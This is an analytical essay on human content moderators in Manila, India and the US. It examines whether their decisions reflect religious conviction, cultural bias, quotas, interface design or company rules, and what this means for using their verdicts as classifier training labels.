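Block and Riesewieck often compare moderators with Christ. Riesewieck told Maier that moderators, like Jesus on the cross, sacrifice themselves for people's sins, but give up their mental health instead of their bodies. He told Buckmaster, in *What I learned about social media moderation while making The Cleaners*, that psychologists had told the directors that people in this job need such a story to bear it. The story gives them a mission, so that watching the videos is no longer merely cruel.

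In these interviews, only the directors make the comparison. Block told Fortmann that a moderator who watches the sins of the world for eight to ten hours "probably cannot help but feel close to Jesus", which is a guess about the moderators' feelings. The directors report that moderators were proud to sacrifice themselves, but they don't quote one who mentions the cross. The idea of taking on other people's sins is also not limited to Catholic countries. Melinda Green, the atheist in Los Angeles, had already called herself a sin-eater, and the directors may have heard her story from Roberts, their adviser.

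A moderator quoted by the Inquirer takes a bleaker view. Her parents had told her to study so that she would not end up cleaning other people's garbage. She says that her job is to make people feel safe online, "but your job is not safe for you". The German word *Opfer* can mean either "sacrifice" or "victim", so an English translator has to choose. "Sacrifice" suggests that the moderator gave herself willingly, while "victim" leaves open whether she had any choice.

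In *The price of a "clean" internet*, a talk at CERN, the directors Block and Riesewieck come closest to saying that a clean internet needs victims. They describe a young man who moderated livestreams of self-harm and later killed himself. According to MediaPost, the filmmakers learned of his death from a teammate's email, which said that he had asked three times for a transfer. The directors call such harm "the price all of us pay" for platforms that seem clean and safe. This is their own judgment on the industry, and they don't attribute it to any moderator.

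They also tell the audience that everybody in the Philippines knows the saying "Cleanliness is next to godliness". Most people who grew up speaking English know it too, and it is usually associated with John Wesley, the English founder of Methodism, so it is weak evidence of anything specific to Filipino Catholics.

### Moderating like Duterte

In No Film School's introduction to its interview, one devout Catholic woman makes the remark about Duterte and deletes both a nude painting of Donald Trump and a photograph of a drowned child. In the accounts by MediaPost, Slotek and the Inquirer, the Duterte supporter is a man. The introduction has evidently merged different people. It suggests that a single moderator's faith and politics explained these decisions, but no such person appears in the other accounts.

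The man's remark also differs between sources. In MediaPost's version, he praises Duterte's efforts to make the country safe and says, "I’m doing just the same in my job", adding that he protects the people who use the app. In their talk, Block and Riesewieck quote him as saying "What Duterte does on the streets, I do for the internet", right after an estimate that 20,000 people had died in the president's campaign. He may have said both. In the first version, he compares himself to a leader who he believes keeps people safe, while the second makes him seem to compare his work to the killings.

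He also compared himself to a sniper. Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* (2018) describes this as a fight for good against evil. The Inquirer quotes more of the sentence, in which a moderator is like a sniper "targeting users who are breaking rules of the application". He therefore chooses his targets according to the application's rules. His enthusiasm could still matter, since a man who thinks of rule-breakers as enemies may be quick to delete a doubtful post.

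The film shows him going through photographs of victims of drug-related violence and extrajudicial killings. That night he goes with the Duterte Diehard Supporters to a show by the Mocha Girls, a group that campaigned for the president. He has a conflict of interest, because pictures of the dead could embarrass a president he admires, and he could remove many of them as gore without mentioning politics. The Inquirer doesn't report what he decided. If the directors had shown the same photographs to a moderator who opposed Duterte, they could have found out whether the two disagreed.

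Riesewieck told PBS that he and Block had worried that people might make the comparison without knowing what it meant, so they discussed politics with their interviewees at length. The moderators insisted on their view. This is good evidence that the man meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether he ever deleted a post for the president's sake.

### The painting of Trump

In 2016 Facebook removed Illma Gore's picture of Donald Trump naked with a very small penis, and shut down the page she relied on as an artist. In Slotek's account of the film, the devout young woman explains the deletion by saying that the small penis means Trump is not a strong leader, and adds, "It degrades Donald Trump’s personality, so it must be deleted."

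The nudity alone would have been enough for a moderator to delete Gore's picture if she believed that approving any nude was the worst mistake she could make. Gore objected that the picture was a representation, not a real body. She had a point, because Facebook's published standards had allowed pictures of painted nudes since 2015. The moderators' rulebook may have been stricter, or the moderator may not have known about the exception.

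But the woman's stated reason is that the picture insults Trump, and she doesn't mention sin in the words Slotek quotes. She may have been applying a rule against bullying to a politician, who would normally have to put up with more mockery than a private person. She may also think that people should not humiliate a leader. This is the most likely case of conviction among the disputed pictures, though the conviction would be more about respect than chastity.

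Her explanation would be lost if her decision became a training label. The software would probably record a deletion and perhaps the category "nudity", and a developer would have no way to learn that she had also objected to the satire.

### The drowned children and Abu Ghraib

Khaled Barakeh, a Syrian artist, posted an album of seven photographs in late August 2015 after a boat full of refugees sank off Libya. Most showed drowned children. He told König, in *The Multicultural Graveyard*, that he had left out pictures with recognisable faces. Users shared the album more than 140,000 times, and on 31 August it disappeared.

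Nobody outside Facebook knew why the company had deleted the album. Mirzoeff (2015), in *Facebook Censors Refugee Photographs*, compared the photographs with Facebook's published rule, which forbade sharing graphic images for sadistic pleasure or to glorify violence. The album served neither purpose, and the pictures showed no blood or visible injury. He guessed that a moderator, perhaps in the Philippines, had seen the children's bare torsos and deleted the album in a hurry. He drew on the list of forbidden categories that Chen had seen on the whiteboard in Bacoor, but that list was Whisper's, not Facebook's.

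Facebook, however, said that its systems had mistakenly flagged the album as spam, and it apologised and restored the photographs. The company had an interest in blaming a bug, and "systems" is vague enough to include people. Still, an album that spreads this fast could plausibly trigger a spam filter. If Facebook's account is true, no moderator's faith, politics or ignorance played a part in the removal, and No Film School was wrong to blame a devout Catholic for it. The case also shows that we can't infer from a deletion that a person decided on it, let alone why.

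PARIS LA's *The Cleaners* describes a moderator in the film who mistakes a photograph from Abu Ghraib, of a soldier and his dog taunting a prisoner, for torture by the Islamic State. It is the only account of the scene among those discussed here. American soldiers abused detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, and their snapshots became public in 2004. The best explanation for the mistake is that the moderator didn't know about the abuse. A moderator in their early twenties would have been a small child when the pictures came out. Someone who looks at Islamic State videos all day may also come to expect them.

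The mistake matters because the rules often depend on who made a picture and why. Deleting terrorist propaganda is correct under the rules, so a moderator who mistook the photograph for propaganda could apply them faithfully and still remove evidence of an American crime. Better knowledge of recent history would have helped. Block and Riesewieck told NPR that moderators in Manila got three to five days of training (*'The Cleaners' Looks At Who Cleans Up The Internet's Toxic Content*, 2018).

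### The napalm photograph

The photograph from Vietnam is the best case for testing a moderator's explanation against the rule. Taken in 1972, it shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked and burned from a napalm attack. South Vietnamese planes had hit their own civilians by accident, as *Stringer Man Who Took the Photo Netflix Documentary Review* notes. Some reviews of *The Cleaners* wrongly call the attack American.

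In September 2016 Facebook removed the picture from a Norwegian user's account. It removed the picture again when the newspaper Aftenposten posted it in protest, and again when Norway's prime minister posted it. Facebook first defended the decision, saying it was difficult to allow one photograph of a naked child and not others. A day later its executives reversed the decision.

A person had decided to delete the Napalm Girl photograph, according to WAMC's *With Napalm Girl, Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016). That moderator was not necessarily prudish or ignorant. In October, two former Facebook employees told Reuters that trainers had used the same photograph as an example of what to remove. The trainers acknowledged its historical importance but said it broke the rules because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without consent.

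The report relies on two unnamed people, and Facebook's spokeswoman declined to comment on the training. But it is consistent with the company's first public defence of the removal and with what the moderator in *The Cleaners* says about the picture. MediaPost reports that he knows its significance and decides "based on our guidelines, [with] genitals and minors involved, delete it". POV Magazine adds that he hesitates briefly first.

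This moderator was following the rule, apparently against his own judgment. Riesewieck had told Maier in 2017 that moderators deleted the photograph because they took it for child pornography. But the man he and Block included in the finished film doesn't make that mistake, and by the time they spoke to NPR, they too said the decision followed from the rule against child nudity.

Facebook's executives called the removal a mistake, although the company's trainers had taught moderators to remove the picture. In October 2016 the company announced that it would give more weight to news value, so a decision that was right in August could be wrong in November. A classifier trained on decisions from both periods would get contradictory labels for the same picture, even if nobody's moral beliefs had changed.

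### 25,000 pictures a day

Many articles about the film repeat the figure of 25,000 images. POV Magazine traces it to one moderator, who proudly says he could get into the Guinness Book of Records because he judges that many on a good day. Other writers present his boast as a norm. Slotek gives it as the upper limit for a shift, and The Daily Beast calls it a daily minimum.

The figure of 25,000 items is hard to reconcile with the length of a shift. According to the directors, moderators worked eight to ten hours, which would leave 1.2 to 1.4 seconds per item, even without breaks. Riesewieck told Maier that they had three to five seconds, which allows about 5,800 to 12,000 items. The Los Angeles Times mentions eight seconds, enough for 3,600 to 4,500. In interviews and in their talk, the directors usually say "thousands".

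The record may still be possible in some queues. Block once watched a moderator, working on a laptop at home, deal with each picture within two seconds. A fast worker who scans a grid of thumbnails, as Baybayan did in Bacoor, could also review many pictures. He couldn't reach the record with videos or with posts that he had to read.

Sources also disagree about whether moderators review 25,000 items a day or delete them. PARIS LA reports that more than a thousand moderators in one building each remove 25,000 images a day, for a total of 25 million. This can hardly be right, even if the building served several platforms, because Facebook was getting a little over a million complaints a day in 2016. The Inquirer gives 25,000 as the total that Filipino moderators delete in a day, which would be 25 each for a thousand people. POV Magazine has the most likely version, that a single quick moderator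 reviewed 25,000 items on a good day.

Riesewieck told PBS that the guidelines leave many grey areas, such as art and satire, and that moderators said they had to go by their gut feelings. He said gut feelings mean "nothing else than how are you ideologically and religiously influenced". That explanation is his own theory, whereas the reliance on gut feelings comes from the moderators' testimony. Moderators also develop gut feelings by judging a hundred thousand pictures and seeing an auditor correct some of their decisions, so those feelings may reflect a good deal of the rulebook.

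Fear of punishment could also shape moderators' verdicts. Slotek writes that they could lose the job after three mistakes in a month. Even at 5,800 items a shift, someone who works 20 shifts gives about 116,000 verdicts a month, and nobody makes only three mistakes in that many. The limit makes sense only if it counts just the mistakes that somebody catches, and the Los Angeles Times notes that only a small percentage of the work is reviewed. If approving a nude is the worst of those mistakes, the safe choice is to delete whenever in doubt. Moderators who reason like this would remove too many paintings and breastfeeding pictures. Their verdicts would look prudish whether they were Catholics or atheists, and a classifier trained on those verdicts would learn the bias they share.

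### Generalising about Filipinos

In their interviews, Block and Riesewieck make claims about Filipinos in general, not only the people they filmed. Riesewieck told Maier that Filipinos are extremely devout and loyal to authority, and that they suspect sex and rebellion of being tools of the devil, which "naturally" affects their moderation. Block told Fortmann about Bible verses on T-shirts and about believers who have themselves nailed to crosses in Holy Week. Both directors repeat that about 90 percent of the population is Christian. Block told No Film School that the job was like a religious mission for most of the moderators he met.

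The charge that the directors stereotype a whole people seems to me justified as far as these remarks go. We can infer little about how someone would judge a painting from a psalm on their T-shirt, and nothing about office workers in Manila from the handful of people who re-enact the crucifixion. Researchers have objected to similar cultural explanations of Indian moderators' verdicts. Block and Riesewieck also criticise the vendors for advertising that Filipinos share the West's values, a claim Block calls "not true at all", but they too generalise about what Filipinos are like.

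Their description doesn't clearly support their conclusion. If Filipinos were unusually loyal to authority, we should expect them to follow the rulebook closely, even where it conflicts with their faith. The man who deletes the napalm photograph against his better judgment would then be more typical than a moderator who deletes posts because he considers them sinful.

The film is better evidence than the interviews about it. Its five moderators differ widely. They include a believer ashamed of enjoying what she deletes, a political enthusiast, and a man who recognises a famous photograph and removes it anyway. Block told PBS that the directors spent a long time in Manila before they asked about the job, and Riesewieck added that moderators took part in developing the film. This took patience because the interviewees were taking a risk by talking. Block and Riesewieck said in World Policy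 Journal's *Talking Policy* that they wrote to Facebook and others for a statement and never got a reply.

The demonstrations are also easier to check than most interviews with moderators because outsiders can look up the pictures. Roberts's interviewees spoke in general terms about setting their beliefs aside, and nobody can check their verdicts. Viewers of the film can find Gore's painting and, with a copy of Facebook's 2016 rulebook, see whether the young woman who deleted it was enforcing a rule on nudity or making up one about respect.

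## Indian moderators and the dispute over cultural bias

Americans who moderated for large platforms have blamed Indian teams' mistakes on Indian culture, much as the directors of *The Cleaners* attributed moderators' decisions in Manila to Catholicism. The Americans usually cite Indian moderators' deletion of harmless pictures of people in bikinis. Sabrina Ahmad, who had interviewed moderators in India, rejected the charge in *Don’t Blame Your Indian Content Moderator!* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2019). Researchers who later watched Indian moderators at work found that some of them made odd decisions because they were quicker to make.

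### Bikinis and schoolboys

The bikini story goes back at least to Max Breen, a pseudonym in Roberts's dissertation for a man who had moderated on a temporary contract at a Silicon Valley company with a popular video site. He told her that the company, which she calls MegaTech, had tried outsourcing to India, but it was "such a disaster" that MegaTech cancelled the arrangement and took the work back. The Indian contractors, he said, had been removing pictures of families at the beach in bikinis because they thought the pictures were unfit for the public.

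Breen wasn't a manager and arrived after all this had happened, so he was repeating what he had heard at work. Adrian Chen's story about a company that gave up on India over bikinis may well be the same one, since Roberts thanks Chen in her dissertation for his interest in the subject. Breen also blamed the failure on low pay. He said companies that outsource to India or the Philippines pay very little, and he had found the job miserable even on decent pay.

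MegaTech soon went back to using moderators in India anyway. Josh Santos, who was still working there when Roberts interviewed him, said that about four months into his contract the company gave an Indian team the spam and the pornography, which by his estimate made up 60 to 70 percent of the videos. He too spoke of cultural differences, saying that the Indian team took down acceptable material and left up a lot that was unacceptable. But he also said that the team was new and that MegaTech had trained it less thoroughly than his own, for reasons he couldn't understand.

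One would expect people who don't yet know the rules to make mistakes in both directions. A team that found American videos indecent should mostly have deleted too much. Santos also had a grievance, because the company rated his team partly on how many videos it reviewed, and losing the easy ones cut its volume by more than half.

YouTube's Indian moderators were the more lenient team this time, leaving up a video of schoolboys fighting, which suggests that prudishness doesn't explain their decision. When a user flagged the video again, it went to Julie Mora-Blanco in California, who told Type Investigations, "I didn't know how to more plainly describe what I was seeing."

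Mora-Blanco may have been right, but the article doesn't report that anyone found out the boys' ages. Her answer counted as correct because YouTube's Hyderabad office sent difficult cases to California for a final decision.

American staff also set the standard for nudity. Santos told Roberts that MegaTech claimed to take a global view but removed topless pictures that many Europeans would accept. By that standard, a moderator from Munich who left those pictures up would also have made a cultural mistake, by being too permissive rather than too strict.

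The complaint that best supports the cultural explanation comes from Sabrina Ahmad's interview with Samantha, a moderator at a large video-streaming platform. Samantha said her company had "removed our India team altogether" because norms about sex were different. The Indian moderators would find a video too sexy, and the Americans would reply, "But she's got her clothes on". She said "our India team", so she may have known its work first-hand, unlike Breen. Her employer could also be MegaTech, which ran a big video site and dropped an Indian team too. If so, the stories about women wearing too little may all come from one failed experiment.

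### Training and vague rules

Ahmad's article quotes Samantha but argues against her. Ahmad, who took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, spent a year there interviewing Indian moderators, executives of Indian vendors and policy specialists at American platforms. She concluded that claims of cultural bias were "largely unsupported", and that companies use culture to cover up deeper problems with their policies.

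Her first piece of evidence is training. Aditya, an executive at a vendor, told her that moderators train for three weeks before they work on a live project. If the client is American, the trainers teach American culture, including the accent. Kirit, a moderator, described guidelines of 80 to 90 pages and daily quality reports. The clients included a dating site for people with sexual diseases and one of the world's largest e-commerce platforms, so the moderators had to learn quite different standards.

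Three weeks of training is much longer than the three to five days that the directors of *The Cleaners* reported from Manila. But Aditya's firm sells moderation to foreign clients, which gave him an incentive to call its training strict. We also don't learn how well the lessons worked. Vendors presumably teach American manners because they expect recruits to have different ones. Chen and Ciaran Cassidy filmed such a class for *The Moderators*, a 2017 short documentary. According to Rappler, it shows Indian trainees learning to get over their own ideas of what is culturally inappropriate.

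Ahmad's second argument is that people apply a double standard. They blame an Indian moderator's mistakes on his culture, but blame mistakes by moderators in general on complicated guidelines or poor training. She points out that Facebook's reviewers often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and that even Americans find the policies of American platforms hard to follow.

This is persuasive as a criticism of how people talk about Indian moderators. Santos knew that the Indian team had received less training than his, but he still ended his answer with "cultural differences". Kirit gave a much more ordinary explanation for why some clients were unhappy, which was that some employees are better at the job than others.

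Culture may still have made a difference. Ahmad writes that the training was sometimes insufficient, "especially with regard to sexual content", which is what Breen and Samantha complained about. She suggests that unclear policies are to blame, but a vague rule leaves more room for culture to influence decisions. If the guidelines prohibit "overly sexual" clothing without defining it, a moderator has to rely on what seems overly sexual to her, and people in Hyderabad and San Francisco may well differ. A rule that names the body parts that must be covered leaves them much less to disagree about.

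Ahmad also says that Indian moderators are no more susceptible to bias than moderators anywhere else. Testing this would require comparing Indian and American moderators' decisions on the same pictures. Her article includes no such comparison, and the people who accuse Indian moderators of bias don't have one either. Her evidence supports a more modest claim, that nobody has shown Indian moderators to be more biased than others, which is still relevant to a manager who is about to dismiss a whole team.

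Both sides use "culture" to mean several things. A moderator who deletes a picture of a woman in a bikini may believe that women shouldn't wear bikinis in public, which would be a conviction. She may have no objection to bikinis but see the picture as more sexual than an American would. Or she may think the picture is harmless but expect the client's users to object. Samantha's remark fits any of these explanations. The Indian moderators whom Sabrina Ahmad quotes don't mention religion, and Ahmad doesn't report asking them what they personally thought of the pictures.

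### How much a moderator may decide

A moderator's convictions can affect a verdict only if the job leaves her something to decide. Sana Ahmad, a Berlin researcher, and the sociologist Martin Krzywdzinski investigated this in *Moderating in Obscurity* (2022), which follows Indian moderators through "global value chains", the series of companies and contracts that connects a platform in California to a worker in India. Sana Ahmad's *Who moderates my social media?* (2023) describes her fieldwork and the main findings, and refers readers to the 2022 chapter for more detail.

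She did 35 interviews in India between January and April 2019. Nine were with moderators and three with "content operators", who have wider duties at Indian and regional social media companies. The others were with managers at vendors, domestic social media companies, trade unions and civil society groups. She found most of the workers through a professional networking site and the rest through people she had already met.

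No international platform took part in Ahmad's research, so what she learned about them comes from others. Moderators were also hard to find, because Indian vendors rarely use the term. Ahmad cites the joint chapter for job titles such as "process executive" and "system analyst". She recalls in *Within and Without* (2019) that many people she approached did not know what content moderation meant.

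The platform and the vendor sign an agreement that fixes how much content the vendor will review and how fast. Under these agreements, according to Ahmad, the platform writes the policies, provides or approves the software and manages the training, while the vendor handles wages, leave and discipline. Practice evidently varies, since Aditya spoke of his own firm's trainers. But if MegaTech controlled the training of its Indian team, it was partly responsible for the mistakes Santos noticed.

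Moderators' authority differs by contract. Some can delete a post and even ban the user. Others can only tag the post with the policy it seems to break, and a quality analyst or team leader may then make the final decision. An American who hears that "the India team" removed a post showing a bikini can't tell who made the decision. A moderator who can only tag posts could still label a bikini as nudity because she disapproves of it, but her superior would have to agree. That review might not help much if both grew up with the same ideas about dress.

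The vendor gives each moderator monthly targets, which depend on the type of content and the size of the team. If a moderator misses them, the vendor first warns her, then moves her to simpler work, and eventually dismisses her. She doesn't earn her usual wages during the notice period. This fits Roberts's thesis that the employer's demands override the moderator's own morals. But Ahmad studied working conditions and didn't compare moderators' verdicts, so her interviews show that moderators had little freedom, but not how they used it.

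Vendors offer few promotions, so moderators often advance by changing employers. Habits from the old job may also cause mistakes at the new one. Someone who has spent a year on a strict family site may keep deleting swimsuit pictures at her next job until an auditor corrects her.

One moderator who had worked on live streams told Ahmad about watching people sit and talk and then kill themselves. "It is my job to safeguard the societies", the moderator said. In Manila, the directors of *The Cleaners* heard similar talk of protecting people and connected it with Catholic ideas of sacrifice. According to Ahmad, some of the Indian moderators echoed their managers, who told her that the work was necessary to guard the world against harmful content. Moderators can get a sense of mission from the vendor as well as from church, and perhaps those in Manila did too.

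### Four clicks or two

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) conducted in-depth interviews with 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. In some sessions the moderators shared their screens while they worked, so Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student in Delhi and Queensland, could see which buttons they pressed and which posts they passed over.

The moderators judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. They typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), or one every 19 seconds without a break and every 17 seconds with an hour off. They were also supposed to be right at least 95 percent of the time, which allows about 75 mistakes a day. Facebook wanted the same score from its moderators in Phoenix.

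Chatterjee's team describes the training as vague, which seems inconsistent with Aditya's three strict weeks. The firms may train moderators differently, or an executive may describe the training differently from his workers. Many of the moderators were new graduates who hoped the job would lead to a career in technology. Chatterjee says they were unlikely to complain because so few jobs were available in India.

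One of them was a 28-year-old woman who moderated audio for an Indian social media platform. Some items in her queue were marked for de-ranking, which leaves a post on the site but shows it to fewer people. This took four steps in the software, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She told the researchers she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took. If each step took three seconds, the steps alone would use 12 of a moderator's 19 seconds for de-ranking and six for removal.

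She skipped those items to get around this. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) explain in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* that posts such as impersonations therefore often stayed up at full visibility until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms were instead more likely to remove such posts altogether, because removal took fewer steps. Both may have happened, on different platforms or with different moderators. Skipping a post looks careless or lenient and removing it looks strict, though both are ways to save a few seconds.

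American culture can't explain what the woman did, because she worked for an Indian company. The evidence about her is good, since the researchers asked her reasons and saw the steps on her screen. But she is one person, and 16 interviews can't show how many Indian moderators avoid de-ranking.

A second moderator, who checked text and images, used software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. In principle, the moderator decides whether each highlighted word is an insult, a joke or something innocent. But her supervisor had told her to make sure none of the yellow words remained on the profile, and Chatterjee and colleagues watched her delete them without considering the context.

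She would have had trouble considering it anyway, because the tools often separate a post from the conversation around it. If the software highlights "breast", a moderator who follows the highlighting will delete the word from a cancer patient's profile as readily as from an advertisement for sex. Her deletion reflects the word list rather than prudishness or her upbringing, so a developer would be wrong to count it as an independent human judgment of what the software had found.

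Moderators could hardly consult an 80-page rulebook in 19 seconds, so over time they also made their own short lists of "dos and don'ts", consisting of violations that seemed ethically clear and were easy to remember. Such a list keeps the rule against nudity but may well omit the exception for paintings. Moderators' convictions could also influence the lists unnoticed, because what seems ethically clear depends partly on what a person already believes. A devout moderator, for example, might remember the rules about sex better than those about impersonation. Chatterjee and colleagues don't say whether moderators' lists differed in this way.

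They attribute the pressure to decide quickly partly to insecure jobs. One freelance moderator showed them a message telling her work group that anyone who couldn't meet the targets should leave. They write in their journal article that under such conditions, moderators aim for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. A moderator looks for an answer that a supervisor won't question and reuses it for the next similar post.

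### When haste looks like prudishness

A hypothetical platform allows bikinis, removes nudes, and wants moderators to de-rank pictures of people in see-through underwear. One moderator in Hyderabad thinks such pictures are sinful and removes them all. Her colleague has no objection to them, but he removes them too because he is behind on his target and removing a picture takes two fewer clicks than de-ranking it. The platform's records show the same verdicts for both. A manager in California who reviews the records will see that the Indian team keeps removing pictures of women in lingerie, and may decide that Indians are too conservative for the job.

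The manager could use the same records to separate the two explanations, by comparing how each moderator handles sexual posts and other posts. The colleague in a hurry would probably remove posts that he ought to de-rank whatever they show, including impersonations. The devout moderator would probably handle impersonations and other non-sexual posts correctly and be too strict only about sex. This comparison would work fairly well unless a moderator is both devout and in a hurry.

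The platform could also change the software. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend that every type of decision take the same number of steps, so that moderators don't choose the fastest one to save time. If a platform's Indian moderators stopped removing the underwear pictures after this change, haste would have been the main cause of the removals. If they kept removing them, the manager would have better grounds to suspect that they were acting on moral conviction or had misunderstood the rule. None of the studies of Indian moderators discussed here reports such a trial, though a platform could run one on part of its staff within weeks.

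Haste explains the bikini complaint less well. The rules allowed those pictures, and leaving a picture up presumably takes no longer than removing it, so a hurried moderator would need another reason to remove one. She might fear a harsher penalty for missing a nude than for deleting a swimsuit picture, like the young woman in *The Cleaners* who called approving a nude the gravest error she could make. Software might have marked the bare skin, or her private list might include the rule "no skin". Otherwise, the simplest explanation is Samantha's, that the moderators found such pictures more sexual than Americans did.

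A tight quota could also make a moderator's personal convictions matter more. Chatterjee and colleagues list "subjective perceptions" among four influences on a verdict, along with recognising patterns, sharing knowledge with colleagues and finding faster ways to work. Someone with 19 seconds to decide has little time to question a first impression, which may come from her upbringing.

In *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Management in Indore, Kataria (2026) used focus groups, interviews and observation to study what affects moderators' performance. Complicated or unfamiliar posts made it worse, because they overloaded moderators and forced them to spend time looking things up. Moderators got used to posts that were disturbing but simple, and their performance remained steady, which is a reason to ask how long a team had been working when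 the complaints began. One of the Indian women who label abuse to train AI describes where getting used to such posts can lead when she says in The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* that in the end "you feel blank".

A picture of a bikini is simple, but it might be unfamiliar to a recruit in her first week. If Kataria's findings apply to pictures that embarrass moderators as well as pictures that disturb them, a new team should make fewer excessive deletions with practice. Santos was describing a brand new team, and Breen doesn't say how long MegaTech gave the earlier team before cancelling it.

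Kataria works for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and thanks its business teams for their part in the thesis. Moderators who knew this may have hesitated to tell her that they had deleted a picture because they disliked it or wanted to finish their shift.

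## Facebook and Silicon Valley moderators judging racism

Max Breen blamed MegaTech's Indian contractors for removing beach pictures that the company allowed, but he also wanted to remove videos of people in blackface, which its rules allowed. Blackface is the dark make-up that white performers have long used to caricature Black people. Breen thought the videos were racist and argued with the people responsible for the rule, but they kept it.

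### Blackface at MegaTech

In her 2016 chapter, Roberts quotes Breen, who was 24 and white, as saying that blackface was "not technically considered hate speech by default". He presumably meant that moderators needed something more than the make-up, such as a slur, to remove a video. Such a rule would allow a historian's clip of an old minstrel show, but also a video of a student wearing blackface for Halloween.

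Roberts describes such costumes. In 2010 a young Black man from Alabama, Antoine Dodson, appeared on local television after a man tried to rape his sister. Musicians turned the interview into a song that drew millions of views, and people then posted pictures of themselves dressed as Dodson, some in blackface. Roberts doesn't say whether Breen had to judge any of these.

SecPol (short for Security and Policy), a department of four or five people, set MegaTech's rules and had the final say on what stayed up. Moderators met with SecPol every week and sometimes had extra meetings on a single policy, such as the one on blackface. Between meetings, they could send SecPol a video from the queue and ask why the rules allowed it, or say that it should come down even though no policy covered it. In Phoenix, by contrast, managers discouraged such questions.

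Breen said he had "probably ten meltdowns" about blackface. To his surprise, SecPol's staff never silenced him, but they didn't agree with him and never changed the policy. Roberts told the story differently in a New Yorker interview excerpted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*. In that version, a moderator keeps arguing with his supervisor and "could get no traction". This leaves out that SecPol's staff, who could have changed the rule, heard him patiently and knew his objection well when they rejected it.

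Roberts attributes the refusal to commercial motives. Users may leave a platform they consider too restrictive, which would shrink the audience it offers to advertisers, so MegaTech preferred to allow too much racist material rather than too little. This is plausible, but Breen doesn't report what SecPol said in reply. SecPol may also have feared that a ban would remove videos criticising blackface, or that moderators would disagree about what counted as blackface.

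Several other MegaTech moderators told Roberts they were frustrated at having to let such imagery stand. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts said that people from about six firms had told her they were certain MegaTech was their company. They evidently recognised something in her description, though this doesn't show that all six firms allowed blackface.

### What the verdict leaves out

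Suppose Breen gets a Halloween video with blackface in his queue. He finds it racist but leaves it up because of the rule. A colleague who finds the same video funny also leaves it up. The company records the same verdict for both. If developers use these verdicts as labels, Breen's label will mark the video as acceptable, which is the opposite of what he thinks.

Whether this is a problem depends on the classifier's purpose. If it is meant to enforce MegaTech's rules, Breen's verdict is the right label, and his private opinion would only add noise. But the label is misleading as evidence of what people consider hateful. Thousands of verdicts from dozens of moderators would look like wide agreement that blackface is harmless, when the moderators were only applying a decision by four or five people at SecPol.

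Moderators at MegaTech recorded some of their objections in messages they sent to SecPol with videos from the queue. A developer with both the messages and the verdicts could have matched them to find the videos that moderators approved despite their objections. Roberts doesn't report that anyone did this. The messages would also have understated the disagreement, because moderators who had lost the same argument several times would have had little reason to send another video.

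Josh Sklar, who moderated for Facebook in Austin, Texas, did have to give reasons for his decisions. He told The New Republic that some uses of the N-word took him a long time to judge, because the right decision depended on the context and on whether the word ended in "er" or "a". As he decided, he thought about what he would say if an auditor disagreed. In the weekly audits, moderators had to cite both the policy and the internal guidance on how to apply it.

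A moderator who believed that nobody should post the word would have had to justify deleting it with a rule, not with that belief. Where two rules could apply, he could still act on his conviction by citing the one that gave the result he preferred. Sklar doesn't say that he or anyone else did this, and the audit would have had trouble detecting it.

Sklar later worked on a queue called Ground Truth, where his choices had no effect on the live site. Several moderators were supposed to get the same post, and the company used their answers to refine the policy and, in his words, "possibly train the AI". Comparing their answers can reveal disagreement that would not show up in one moderator's decision. But if everyone follows the rulebook, ten moderators who share Breen's view of blackface would still all approve the video. To learn about their objection, the company would also have to ask them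 whether the rule should allow the post.

### Facebook's moderators in the United States and Ireland

Rae Jereza, an anthropologist who has studied Facebook moderators, draws on moderators' stories in *I'm not this Person* (2024) to argue that factors "adjacent to, and beyond, ideology" also shape their decisions on racist hate speech. Breen's account, by contrast, makes the moderator's conviction and the company's policy seem like the only influences. Jereza writes that researchers have concentrated on racist users and the ideology behind platforms' policies, and have neglected the circumstances in which moderators decide.

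The article takes the perspective of linguistic anthropology, the study of how people use language in their social lives. A researcher in this field studies how a moderator tells a story as well as what happened in it. For example, a switch from "I deleted it" to "we have to delete it" can show whether the moderator regards the decision as her own.

If Jereza is right, a racist post that stays up doesn't prove that either the moderator or the rulebook is racist. Accounts from elsewhere suggest that the moderator might have worried about having to defend himself in an audit, as Sklar did, or avoided a verdict that took four steps, as a moderator in India did. Even at MegaTech, ideology doesn't explain everything. Breen had clear views on blackface, but they didn't prevail because he had no authority over the rule.

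An earlier article, *Corporeal moderation* (Jereza, 2021), draws on ethnographic fieldwork in the United States and Ireland with moderators who worked for Facebook through other companies. It is mainly about affective labour, the work of managing feelings. Jereza argues that moderators do this work both for themselves and for the platform. One of these moderators, Olivia, appears in the Prindle Institute's *Content Moderation and Emotional Trauma*. Her job included flagging videos of dead bodies. Her rule defined a dead body as one that does not move after violence or another trauma "that could reasonably result in death".

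With this definition, Olivia didn't have to establish that anyone had died, or decide whether the video was too upsetting to show. She also prepared for her shifts by watching violent videos to dull her reactions. Her feelings could then interfere less with the work, though she may also have lost a useful warning sign.

Miles Pham relied on visceral reactions as a moderator for a chat platform that Roberts, Wood and Eadon call FanBase in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*. Pham told them that with gore "you kind of know very quickly", and that a reaction within two seconds was "good enough" to warn or ban the user or delete the post. Olivia's queue included hate speech as well as dead bodies. If moderators grow numb to slurs in the same way, they may find it easier to apply a lenient rule and be less likely to object to it. This is only a guess, but a company could check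 it by asking new and experienced moderators what they think of the same posts.

### Black staff and the N-word

For Black moderators, a racist post may be an attack on people like themselves. In *The Distinct Impacts of Content Moderation*, Khine and Navaroli (2022) set out to study how regulating hate speech affects Black people who moderate content or enforce platforms' policies. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former senior policy official at Twitter and the streaming site Twitch, published her findings in Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* (2023). She interviewed six Black Americans who had worked at 12 technology companies between them.

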